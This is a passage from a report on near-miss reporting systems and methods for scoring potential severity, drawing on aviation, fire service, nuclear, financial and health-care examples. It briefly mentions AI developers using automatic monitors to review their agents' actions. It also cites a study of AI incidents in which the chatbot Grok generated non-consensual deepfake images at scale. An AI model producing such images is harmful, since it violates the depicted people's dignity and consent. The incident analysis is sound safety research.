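People also report for reasons other than immunity. AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42% of ASRS reports had nothing to do with broken rules. A company that cannot offer legal immunity may therefore still get many useful reports. However, pilots have known for decades that NASA will protect them, and a new system has no such reputation.

### The fire service system and the Defense Department study

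NASA lists firefighting among the fields that have borrowed its model. Reports to the US fire service's near-miss system are confidential, and Firehouse's *Reviving the National Near Miss Reporting System* describes how fire service experts review each one, publish it and turn some into training material. (Wildland fire agencies also have their own system, SAFENET.)

*From infancy to adolescence* (Taylor and Lacovara, 2015) evaluated the near-miss system and found that it was collecting many injury events. Such reports can be useful, but they mean that the total is not a count of near-misses. One likely reason for them is that an injury is hard to hide. ISHN describes the same tendency in industry, where people report events that were too severe or too public to leave out, along with harmless ones such as paper cuts. The most important events for a near-miss system to collect are those in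 between, which could have killed someone but which nobody else saw.

The fire service experts also remove manufacturers' names before publication. This may make departments and their lawyers more comfortable, but if one model of breathing apparatus keeps failing, readers of the published reports can't see the pattern. Until 1995, NASA similarly removed the make and model of aircraft from the aviation database. De-identification should hide who was involved without hiding what failed, but in a small organisation that may not be possible. Somebody inside the system should at least be able to search the details left out of the public version.

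The US Defense Department asked CNA, a non-profit research organisation, how the department could improve its near-miss reporting. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting* (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025) compares the data fields that military and civilian systems collect. It also draws on interviews with six experts from the armed services and 13 from outside the department, in health care, retail, transport and warehousing, food services and construction. The military experts worked on systems including the Navy's records of crane operations, an Army system for faults in parachuted cargo and an Air Force programme in which aircrew report safety concerns.

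The promising practices identified in the study include shared definitions, which would let the armed services combine their figures, and feedback to reporters, which is harder to give when reports are anonymous. The study also recommends setting priorities by potential severity, using language models to sort reports, and using sensors and cameras. These practices are reasonable to try, but the study only compared forms and interviewed nineteen experts, so it shows which practices people value without showing whether they prevent accidents.

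### When more reports mean fewer events

Suppose a fire agency receives 100 near-miss reports one year and 150 the next. Managers may see a 50% rise in danger, while the safety officer who ran a reporting campaign sees success. Neither can tell from the reports alone, because the number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = amount of work × events per unit of work × reporting rate

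If the campaign raised the reporting rate from 10% to 20%, the agency had 100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000 events in the first year and 150 ÷ 0.20 = 750 in the second. Events fell by a quarter even though reports rose by half. The table compares this with two other explanations for the same 150 reports.

| | Reports | Reporting rate | Events | Shifts worked | Events per 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
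| Second year, if people reported more | 150 | 20% | 750 | 10,000 | 7.5 |
| Second year, if the work became more dangerous | 150 | 10% | 1,500 | 10,000 | 15 |
| Second year, if there was twice as much work | 150 | 10% | 1,500 | 20,000 | 7.5 |

Events have fallen whenever the reporting rate grew by a larger factor than the number of reports. Here the rate doubled while reports grew 1.5 times. A drop in reports can also mislead. If managers start punishing people who report, the count falls and the site looks safer.

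The number of reports depends partly on how much work is being done. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. NASA (2021) attributes the fall to reduced flying during the pandemic, so it doesn't mean that aviation became 39% safer.

ASRS intake has also grown far faster than its alerts. NASA's totals imply that ASRS received an average of roughly 30,000 reports a year before 2014 and 93,000 a year in the decade after. Analysts sent about 156 alerts a year in both periods, if NASA's breakdown of alerts by subject counts each alert once. The extra reports may have mostly described hazards that NASA already knew about, or the staff may only be able to prepare a limited number of alerts each year.

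The FAA advises against using ASRS data to determine trends or how common different kinds of event are. Nobody verifies the reports except through the alert process, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's. People's willingness to report also varies between groups and with how severe they think an event was. Even 500 reports of chart errors therefore can't establish that such errors are increasing. The FAA does consider the reports very useful for identifying hazards and precursors. For example, a single credible report can establish that a chart is wrong.

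The number of reports can also differ from the number of events. ASRS merges several accounts of one event, but the EU's count of technology failures at financial firms seems to include each firm's report separately. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). NoCash, a Romanian financial news site, reports that supervisors attributed peaks in February, April and May to shared events, such as an outage of the TARGET2 payment system. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) adds that reporting practices were inconsistent across the EU, so comparisons between countries are also doubtful.

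According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the supervisors stressed that the total did not indicate structural weakness, because the direct impact on clients and transactions was generally limited. They are right that the total alone proves little, but limited impact doesn't prove much either, because it measures only actual severity.

### Estimating what people leave out

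Exposure data, which measure how much work people did, are usually the easiest correction to obtain. An agency already knows how many shifts its crews worked, and dividing the number of reports by the number of shifts removes one of the three unknowns. The measure should match the hazard. For falling trees, hours spent in burnt stands are a better measure than total hours on fires.

The reporting rate is harder to find because it requires a second source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Observers might watch a random selection of shifts, record 50 near-misses and find that crews reported only five of them. The estimated reporting rate would be 10%, so an agency with 100 reports would have had about 1,000 events. But with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, which would mean between about 450 and 3,000 events. The observers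 would need to record about 200 events in each year to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20%. They would also have to avoid prompting the crews to report more than usual.

Hospitals have done this with patient records. A reviewer looks for signs that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion, and a second review determines whether the treatment harmed the patient. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review that concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of the harmful events this method finds. Another study, cited in *Patient safety in primary care*, found that voluntary reporting missed 90% of such events.

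A hospital where staff report 4% of events could double its reports without any change in safety if staff began to report 8%. Estimates of unreported injuries based on record review can't simply be applied to near-misses, because a nurse who notices the wrong drug and puts it back leaves no trace in the patient's file.

Reporting rates can be much higher. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. A bird strike may leave a dent or a carcass for someone else to find, which few near-misses do. Still, the example suggests that giving several groups their own way to report can fill gaps that a single group would leave.

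Flight recorders, radar and cameras register a near-collision whether or not anyone reports it, and some AI developers similarly use automatic monitors to review what their AI agents do. A detector's count depends on its coverage and threshold, so installing more cameras will raise the total, just as a reporting campaign does. But engineers know when they changed the settings and can often run old recordings through the new ones. Detectors find only what somebody designed them to look for, however, and rarely show why a pilot or driver acted as they did. For example, a camera can show how often trucks pass too close to workers, but it may take a driver to explain that a heap of excavated earth blocks the view.

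### Adding minor incidents together

An organisation that collects good reports can still dismiss them one by one. Some rules prevent this by requiring organisations to assess related events as a single incident. A detailed example is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major failures of their information and communication technology.

European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". An incident must affect critical services. It must also either involve a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, or meet at least two of six thresholds, which in simplified form are:

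- **Clients and transactions:** more than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the relevant financial counterparties, or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions.
- **Reputation:** for example, media coverage or repeated complaints.
- **Duration:** an incident longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports critical functions.
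- **Geography:** an impact in two or more member states.
- **Data:** a loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost:** more than €100,000.

Incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria above. Firms must check for such incidents every month. The rule exempts microenterprises and certain firms under DORA's simplified regime. The Commission reasons that recurring incidents can reveal significant weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risk. Under a companion regulation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), firms report these incidents in aggregated form.

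For example, a bank's payment service might fail three times in five months because of the same faulty software update. Each failure lasts 50 minutes, costs €40,000 and stays below every threshold, so none is major on its own. Together they cause 150 minutes of downtime and cost €120,000, which exceeds two thresholds, so the bank has to report them. This assumes that the bank should add the figures, which the regulation does not state explicitly. If each failure had affected the same 6% of clients, the bank could argue that the total was 6% rather than 18%.

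Anyone copying the rule should consider its gaps. A fault that recurs every seven months never qualifies. Each firm looks only at its own incidents, so if the same supplier's software fails once at each of ten banks, no bank has a recurring incident. Firms also have to identify the apparent root cause of minor incidents, which is difficult if staff close those cases without recording a cause.

The rule's main problem for near-misses is that it mostly adds up harm. Ten failures that a backup system caught before any customer noticed add up to no downtime and almost no cost, even if the backup was the last barrier each time. Under the intrusion test, however, a break-in to a critical system counts as major because of what it may lead to, whatever it has done so far. A rule for near-misses would need to consider related events together and judge them by their potential harm, perhaps by requiring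 a review whenever two events in six months share a cause and either could have killed someone.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses DORA's approach in a set of criteria for AI incidents and applies them to ten cases. In one case, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, too low to escalate, while the whole set would reach four or five. But elsewhere they write that the case did not reach level four in any category of harm, because the scale's descriptions don't fit harms such as loss of dignity. Combining events therefore helps only if the scale can measure the harm they cause together.

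For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This method would also suit a steady flow of minor near-misses, but only if the reporting rate is stable. Otherwise, a successful campaign to increase reporting will look like a rise in near-misses.

### Targets for the number of reports

Some companies set a target for the number of reports, such as two per worker per month. Critics object that this produces trivial reports. An ISHN article calls these "softball" near-misses, such as seeing a deer on the shoulder of the highway on the way to work. The article offers no data, but the objection is plausible. Reporting a deer takes a minute and embarrasses no one, while a driver who reports almost hitting a colleague may spend an afternoon answering questions. Both reports count equally towards the target, so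 most people will report the easier one.

A short campaign with a reporting target could be justified at a site where nobody reports anything. Trivial reports may do little damage if someone can screen them quickly, and people who get used to reporting small things may be readier to report large ones. A permanent target is harder to defend, because it makes the count useless for detecting change and fills the file with cases that analysts must read past. Finding hazards also doesn't require large numbers of reports. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) notes that a few near-misses may be enough to identify a hazard.

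A better measure for managers is the share of independently observed near-misses that someone also reported, counting only those that could have killed or seriously injured someone. Trivial reports, such as those about deer, don't raise that figure. Where independent observation is too expensive, managers could track how quickly reporters get an answer and how many reports lead to a completed repair, although staff can inflate the second figure with easy repairs. A target for reports of high potential severity would give people a reason to exaggerate, so someone other than the reporter or the manager whose bonus depends on the number would have to rate severity.

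## Scoring a near-miss by what it could have caused

Rating potential severity means estimating the harm from an accident that never happened. A supervisor can do this in a few minutes with a list of questions, while a nuclear engineer may need months and a computer model of the plant. Four methods, from least to most effort, are a decision tree, a matrix of severity and likelihood, an aviation method that considers the safety barriers that remained, and a calculation of the probability of reactor damage.

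### Decision trees for SIF potential

Some companies use a rule of thumb to find events with SIF potential. Under one such rule, which the safety software vendor Wolters Kluwer attributes to the Campbell Institute, an event qualifies if it could have killed or seriously injured someone "if not for one single factor", such as where a person stood or the time of day. The falling tree qualifies because only the timing of a water break kept the crew away from it. But nearly everything else qualifies too, even tripping on a carpet, since the person could have died if the carpet had been at the top of a staircase.

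Hallowell (2023), in *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model*, set out a stricter tree for the Edison Electric Institute, an association of US electricity companies. He and 20 safety leaders from the industry had tried the usual lists of dangerous situations, such as confined spaces and suspended loads, and found that the lists never gave a rater grounds for answering no. Their tree has four questions:

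1. Was high energy present? "High" means more than 500 foot-pounds, or about 680 joules. An eight-pound tool 70 feet up has 560 foot-pounds. Raters can skip the arithmetic in common cases, such as a person four feet or more above the ground or contact with at least 50 volts.
2. Did a high-energy incident occur? The energy must have escaped control, and a worker must have touched it or been within six feet of it. If the worker had no clear way out, any distance counts.
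3. Did anyone suffer a serious injury?
4. Was a direct control present? A machine guard or a fall-arrest harness counts. A warning sign, training or a hard hat does not.

| Class | High energy | High-energy incident | Direct control | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy serious injury or fatality | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Potential serious injury or fatality | Yes | Yes | No | No |
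| Capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exposure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Success | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Low-energy serious injury or fatality | No | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Low severity | No | No | Not applicable | No |

The "capacity" class settles a case that had divided the team. A worker fell from a height of 20 feet, and a harness caught them unhurt. Half the team thought the harness had removed the danger, and the other half thought any fall into a harness was potentially fatal. Hallowell recommends putting as much effort into investigating a potential serious injury as an actual one, since only the outcome differs. Capacity, exposure and success come in a second tier.

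Fixed limits make the decision tree easy to apply, but they also cause its typical error, misjudging events just outside a limit. On the hillside, the crew was at the truck, more than six feet from where the tree landed. A rater who follows the definition literally would find no high-energy incident and class the event as an exposure, the same as a dead tree still standing. A fire agency using the decision tree would need to replace the six-foot limit with the distance a falling trunk can reach.

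The energy limit probably errs in the other direction. Hallowell writes that a serious injury is the most likely result above 500 foot-pounds, or about 680 joules. But his appendix gives a medical case or lost work as the most likely result between 500 and 1,500 joules. A low limit is cautious, but it puts more events in the top tier.

The table also has no row for a serious injury that happened despite a direct control. Hallowell defines a direct control as one that should prevent such injuries, so after an injury the rater will tend to conclude that the control was missing or faulty. A company therefore can't use these classes to test how well its direct controls work.

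### Severity and likelihood in a matrix

A risk matrix adds the likelihood of harm, which the decision tree leaves out. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes it as a simple way to assess risk quickly and decide whether to act. In the agency's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the rater chooses one of five severity levels, from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible), and one of five probability levels, from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable). The combination falls into one of three bands: intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. The rater needs only a description of the hazard and a rough idea of how often it causes harm.

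Raters typically err by taking the severity from one outcome and the probability from another. Birds often hit aircraft, and in rare cases a bird strike has brought one down. A rater who combines "frequent" with "catastrophic" gets 5A, an intolerable rating that would require stopping flights whenever a bird dents a nose cone. The rater should instead combine "frequent" with "minor", or "extremely improbable" with "catastrophic", both of which rate as tolerable. The form cannot prevent the mistake, because it has one box for severity and one for probability but nothing to show that both must describe the same outcome.

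Likelihood is harder to rate for a near-miss than for a hazard, which is what the matrix was designed to assess. Because a near-miss has already happened, a rater might take "how likely is it?" to mean the chance that it will happen again, the chance that it would have killed someone this time, or the chance of a death from this hazard next year. Raters who agree on all the facts can therefore give different answers. An organisation that uses a matrix for near-misses should state on the form which probability raters should estimate.

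### The credible accident and the barriers left

A working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) dealt with this problem by replacing likelihood with a question about barriers. Its method, event risk classification, scores an event using two questions: if the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome, and how effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident? The table gives the default scores from the group's manual.

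| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (aircraft lost or several deaths) | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major (one or two deaths, or several serious injuries) | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two airliners converge in cloud. In one case, the pilots climb in response to a collision alarm, with time to spare. In the other, the alarm is broken and the aircraft happen to pass 200 feet apart. The credible accident is a collision in both cases, but the first event might score 102 and the second 2,500. The method separates working safeguards from luck, a distinction the NWCG's definition of a near-miss does not make. No barrier remained between the falling tree and the crew, so that event would score 2,500 if the rater thought the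 tree could have killed several of them, or 500 if one or two.

The European Union has put similar reasoning into law. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020) reproduces a regulation under which the rater first identifies the most likely type of accident the occurrence could have escalated to, then estimates the potential loss of life partly from the size of the aircraft. The number of seats on an aircraft is known, so this method leaves less to the rater's imagination than asking how bad the occurrence could have been.

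ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes the method as simple and far less subjective than an ordinary matrix, but gives no figures on how often raters agree. It also lists several limits. Users must first model the barriers in their own operation, and the method assumes that accidents follow a linear chain of causes. Nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and the working group no longer meets. The group did not design it for other industries, so a fire agency or a software company would be using it without any evidence that it works there.

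The typical error in this method is misjudging the remaining barriers, and the scoring magnifies it. Moving one column to the right, from "minimal" to "not effective", multiplies the score by about five. ICAO suggests adding up scores over time to see whether risk is rising. But one event at 2,500 outweighs 24 events at 102, so a monthly total may double because one rater trusted an alarm less than a colleague did. Anyone reading such a total should check which events account for most of it.

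### The probability of core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses calculation where the other methods rely on judgement. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. The NRC created the programme after a review committee called in 1978 for more use of operating data, and after the accident at Three Mile Island the following year.

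The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes a three-stage review. First, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory compare each plant report with set criteria, such as a failed safety system or a loss of outside power. This eliminates about 85% of reports. Next, an analyst reviews the rest, often using simple worst-case assumptions, and drops an event if, for example, the degraded equipment could still have done its job. The remaining events get a detailed analysis using that plant's risk model, which combines the chances that pumps, generators and operators will fail.

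If something upset the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the chance that core damage would follow. If equipment was broken but nothing upset the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken generator raises the expected rate of core damage from 1 to 5 in 100,000 a year and goes unnoticed for three months. The chance of core damage then rises by 4 in 100,000 a year for a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000.

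The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability that it could have led to core damage is at least 1 in 1,000,000. It calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 or more and significant at 1 in 1,000 or more, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

In August 2020, a severe windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. Operators restored it to the safety systems about 25 hours later. NRC analysts put the mean probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. The most likely path to damage, which accounted for about 35% of that probability, required both emergency diesel generators and two backup cooling systems to fail, and operators to be unable to restore power within 30 minutes. According to NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the emergency systems remained functional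 and there were no violations, so a rating based on harm or on fault would have been close to zero.

Scoring events regardless of fault can capture some that an inspection would drop. After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, reviewers found no failing by the operator that explained it, so the inspection process never produced a final risk score. Analysts in the precursor programme then calculated a risk score of 1 in 100,000 for one reactor and half that for the other, so the failure counted as a precursor at both.

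The method's characteristic error is false precision. Duane Arnold fell just short of "significant", but a modest change in the model's assumptions could have put it over that threshold. The lower threshold, for precursors, also produces odd results, because for upsets it depends on what is routine at each plant. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts a loss of outside power at South Texas, with a probability of 4 in a million, as a precursor. It excludes a transformer fire and reactor shutdown at Waterford, with a probability of 6 in a million, because Waterford's own threshold was 18 in a million. The model also covers only core damage, so it leaves out incidents such as a valve nearly crushing a worker.

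Screening keeps the work manageable. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141. Analysts found that 16 of the other 24 were not precursors. The remaining eight yielded nine precursors, because one report covered two reactors. A tenth precursor, another failed generator at Waterford, was identified through an inspection. The plant had not filed an event report about it.

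A detailed analysis can take months, so the NRC runs a separate, rougher assessment within several days of an event to decide how many inspectors to send. Few organisations have anything like a reactor model, but they can use the same reasoning. Suppose the crew on the hillside spent 50 minutes of every hour digging where the tree fell, and a tree falling among them would hit somebody one time in four. The chance of a casualty was then 5/6 × 1/4, or about 1 in 5. Both inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets a colleague dispute the one-in-four figure without disputing the whole rating.

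### How much of the risk a few reports carry

Probabilities also show how unevenly reports deserve attention. In a hypothetical case, an organisation receives 200 reports of minor events in a year. Of these events, 190 each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing one person, and the other ten each had a 1-in-100 chance.

| | 190 reports | 10 reports | Total | Share carried by the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
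| Expected deaths at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | 0.0019 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 98% |
| Expected deaths at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 34% |

On the first set of estimates, an analyst who studied only the ten reports would cover nearly all the risk with 5% of the work. On the second, the same analyst would miss two-thirds of the risk. The analyst should still study the ten first, because each carries ten times as much risk as any of the others, but the organisation could no longer safely close the other 190.

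It could take years of reports to show which estimate is right. Even if each event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, there is an 83% probability that none of the 190 does. To rule out 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the organisation would need about 3,000 such events without a death, which is almost sixteen years of reports. It would be quicker to have someone work out what each event in a random sample of the 190 could have caused. If two or three turn out to belong with the ten, the first sorting was poor.

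The 190 may also take less work to address than 190 separate problems would. If 150 of them concern the same loading bay, one repair could remove most of their combined risk.

Risk is spread about as unevenly across real reactor events as across the invented ones. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. The two it classed as important, one of which must be Duane Arnold, account for about 65% of the total risk. That share comes from the same models that produced the scores, so it too would fall if the models understated the risk of the smaller events.

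A matrix can hide this unevenness. Many organisations number both scales from one to five and multiply them. Suppose a rater gives all 200 reports a five for severity, then gives the 190 a one for likelihood and the ten a four. The 190 score 5 each and the ten score 20 each, for totals of 950 and 200. The ten account for 98% of the expected deaths but only 17% of the total score, because three steps on the likelihood scale stand for a thousandfold difference in probability. Scores like these can rank events but are unsuitable for adding. The ARMS values suit addition better because they rise in large multiples, although they too are rough.

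### Near-misses that look like successes

Even a good method fails if its users take a harmless outcome as proof that the danger was small. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how a near-miss affects people's judgment of a manager. Their participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks under time pressure. Three versions of the story differed only in the ending: the mission succeeded, a design flaw caused trouble but chance saved the spacecraft, or the same flaw ended the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

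In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew of earlier near-misses in such conditions were more willing to drive, although everyone was told the same probability of damage. This result is more worrying for a reporting system because it suggests that circulating near-miss reports could make people bolder. Readers of a report that opens with "no injuries" and ends with "the crew resumed work" may conclude that the work is safe. It would be better to open with what could have happened and what prevented it. The decisions in the experiment were hypothetical, however, and people who have just watched a tree land where they were digging may react differently.

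NASA had many capable engineers, but it reasoned the same way before the loss of *Columbia*. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The ramp responsible for the accident, near the front of the shuttle, had shed foam on six earlier flights that the board knew of. In October 2002, a piece from that ramp dented a metal ring on one of the booster rockets. Managers didn't classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have obliged engineers to resolve the problem before flying again. They asked for a study instead, and its deadline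 slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight.

The earlier flights were much weaker evidence of safety than managers took them to be. *Columbia* was on the 113th shuttle mission. If 112 flights pass without a loss from foam, the chance of such a loss could still be as high as about 1 in 37 per flight, at 95% confidence. The six earlier occasions when foam came off the ramp are weaker evidence still. After six harmless strikes or misses, the chance of disaster could be as high as 39% each time, at the same confidence level. These calculations assume that all flights were alike, which they weren't, but even with better records, six lucky outcomes would not have proved that the foam was safe.

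A scoring method might not have saved *Columbia*, because the score would have depended on what the rater believed about foam. Under the ARMS questions, a rater who thought that foam could break the wing would have given the October event 2,500, since the crew had no means of repairing a wing in orbit. But many managers believed that foam was too light to do serious damage. They would have named minor damage as the most credible accident, and the score could then not have exceeded 100, however they rated the barriers. Investigators fired foam at a wing panel only after the disaster, and it knocked a hole about 16 inches wide in the panel. If a low rating depends on a physical assumption that can be tested, the rating should remain provisional until someone tests the assumption.

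One person can partly correct for outcome bias, with little work, by removing the ending from a report before another person rates it. The experts in the construction study rated the 38 incidents this way, without knowing who got hurt. In the hillside case, the rater would read that eight people were digging beneath a dead tree with burnt roots and that nobody had checked it. The rater would learn about the tree's fall and the water break only after writing down a score. Removing the ending doesn't correct a shared false belief, such as the one about foam.

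### Raters who disagree, and worst cases that grow

Hallowell's team measured how much safety practitioners disagree by sending 113 of them four versions of a story in which a worker is 70 feet up with an eight-pound tool and other people are working below.

| Version | Share who saw SIF potential | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lanyard on the tool, not dropped | 68% | 4.5 |
| Tool falls to the ground, nobody hurt | 93% | 4.89 |
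| Tool falls, lanyard catches it | 62% | 4.5 |
| Tool falls, lanyard catches it, and a barrier keeps people out below | 35% | 4.4 |

Nearly all the raters agreed about the tool that hit the ground, but they split roughly two to one on the other cases. Raters on both sides were confident, so a rater's confidence doesn't predict whether a colleague would agree. They seem to have disagreed about how much credit to give a barrier, since the height and the tool were the same in every case.

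Hallowell reports 65% agreement in the survey, but that figure seems wrong. It matches the average share of people who answered yes. If agreement means the share on the majority side, as he uses the term elsewhere, the average is 72%. The team's own agreement on ten real cases was about 60%, where 50% would mean an even split.

With the new tree, agreement rose to about 95%. But the raters had written the tree themselves and had spent 40 cases arguing over its wording. Their agreement shows that a group can learn to rate alike, but not that a supervisor using the guide for the first time will reach the same answer. The 90% agreement that Martin and Black reported among their raters has the same limitation. A better test would give the guide to people from other companies and have them rate new cases separately.

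People can also agree on a score that is wrong. Everyone who applies the six-foot rule literally will agree that the falling tree was only an exposure, and NASA's managers largely agreed about foam but were wrong. An organisation can measure agreement in an afternoon, whereas checking accuracy takes years of accident data or a physical test, so it is likely to improve agreement and assume the scores are accurate.

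Analysts tend to imagine more severe worst cases when asked whether an event *could* have killed someone. Hallowell's team concluded that a creative enough analyst can always answer yes, since even a fall on level ground can be fatal if the person hits their head. They instead asked whether death or serious injury was the most likely outcome.

That wording can exclude too much. In the invented set of 200 reports, even the ten worst events would have ended harmlessly 99 times out of 100, so death was not the most likely outcome of any of them. The ARMS question avoids this problem because the assessor first supposes that the event had become an accident, then chooses the most credible result. That result would probably be a bruise for a worker who trips and a death for a crew under a falling tree. The assessor accounts for the chance of the accident separately, by considering the barriers.

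Raters can also avoid far-fetched worst cases by writing down the path from the event to the harm. For the tree, the rater only has to imagine it falling a few minutes earlier. For the worker who trips on a carpet, the rater has to add a staircase, a bad landing and perhaps nobody nearby to call for help. There is no correct number of changes to allow, but a reviewer can compare two written paths and see that one needs far more bad luck. Having two people independently rate a sample of reports every month also helps. If they disagree mainly about barriers, as the practitioners with the lanyard did, the guide needs a clearer rule about barriers rather than another training course on hazards.

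### Choosing events for what they can teach

All these methods are based on the idea that the most dangerous events deserve the most investigation. England's health service has moved partly away from that idea. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) replaced a system in which hospitals had to investigate every incident that qualified as "serious". Each organisation now draws up a plan from its own data and chooses which incidents to examine closely according to how much it expects to learn from them. Some investigations remain compulsory, including those into deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care.

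The argument for this is that investigators may learn little from a high-risk incident. If a hospital has investigated thirty falls and knows that the ward has too few staff at night, a thirty-first investigation will reach the same conclusion. The time would be better spent hiring staff or investigating an unfamiliar error with a new infusion pump, even if that error did less harm and seems less likely to kill. The value of an investigation is the harm its findings will prevent, which may be none if everyone already knows them.

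A reactor event can have a low risk score and still be worth learning from. One that the NRC screened out in 2024 happened at Watts Bar, where one of two parallel cooling systems was down for planned maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve on the other. The plant had neither system until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later. Inspectors rated the event as very low in safety significance, which is reasonable for such a short loss. But someone choosing events for what they could teach might well pick this one, to find out why it was so easy to disable the only working system and whether the operator on the next shift would also notice the mistake within four minutes.

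If incidents are selected by how much can be learned from them, a hazard that everyone understands but nobody has fixed can drop off the list while it still threatens people. Foam on the shuttle could have looked like that by 2002, because it was a familiar problem already under study. A manager can also avoid investigating an embarrassing event by saying there is nothing to learn from it, and that is harder to check than a claim about energy or barriers. Nobody can be certain what an investigation will find before it starts.

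Risk scores favour dangers that raters already know how to estimate. The first event of a new kind may get a low score because no rater can picture the accident it could lead to. Organisations with new technology have more such events than most, and they should reserve some investigation time for reports that puzzle people, whatever the score.

The two approaches conflict less if they're used for different decisions. Potential severity should determine how quickly someone with authority hears about an event and makes the work safe, since a crew shouldn't keep digging under dead trees just because the danger is already well known. Expected learning can then determine how long analysts spend on the causes. After a thirtieth report of a known fatal hazard, work would stop immediately and analysts would conduct a short inquiry, mainly into why the previous twenty-nine reports had not led to a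 fix.

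## How wildland fire agencies collect and use near-miss reports

US wildland fire agencies have run a national near-miss system for firefighters on the ground since 2000. Many of the reports concern hazards the agencies have known about for decades, such as dead trees, faulty radios and fires lit without warning to nearby crews. The public records are therefore useful for studying what happens to repeated reports of a familiar hazard, though they are a poor guide to how dangerous the work is.

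### The channels and who chooses them

A firefighter who sees a tree fall where a crew was digging can report it in several ways, and managers can order a more thorough review.

| Channel | What it takes in | Who starts it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFENET | Unsafe conditions, near-misses and risky operations on the ground | Anyone with first-hand knowledge | A public report without personal names, sometimes with an agency response |
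| SAFECOM | Anything that could lead to an aviation mishap, and examples of good practice | Anyone involved in Interior Department or Forest Service aviation | An aviation safety report |
| Rapid Lesson Sharing | Any lesson from fire work, with or without an accident | Anyone with a lesson to share | A short account for other crews |
| Facilitated Learning Analysis | An accident or near-miss that managers want to understand | Agency managers | A longer account based on what the participants saw and thought |
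| Serious accident investigation | Mainly deaths, severe injuries and costly damage | National officials | A formal report on what happened and why |

Firefighters can file a report through SAFENET, SAFECOM or Rapid Lesson Sharing without a manager's permission, even when an event had only the potential to cause harm. The SAFENET protocols, for example, describe SAFECOM as a place to report any condition or act with the potential to cause a mishap. Managers decide whether to commission a learning analysis or an investigation. Under the Red Book, whether national or local managers make that decision depends mostly on the actual severity of the event.

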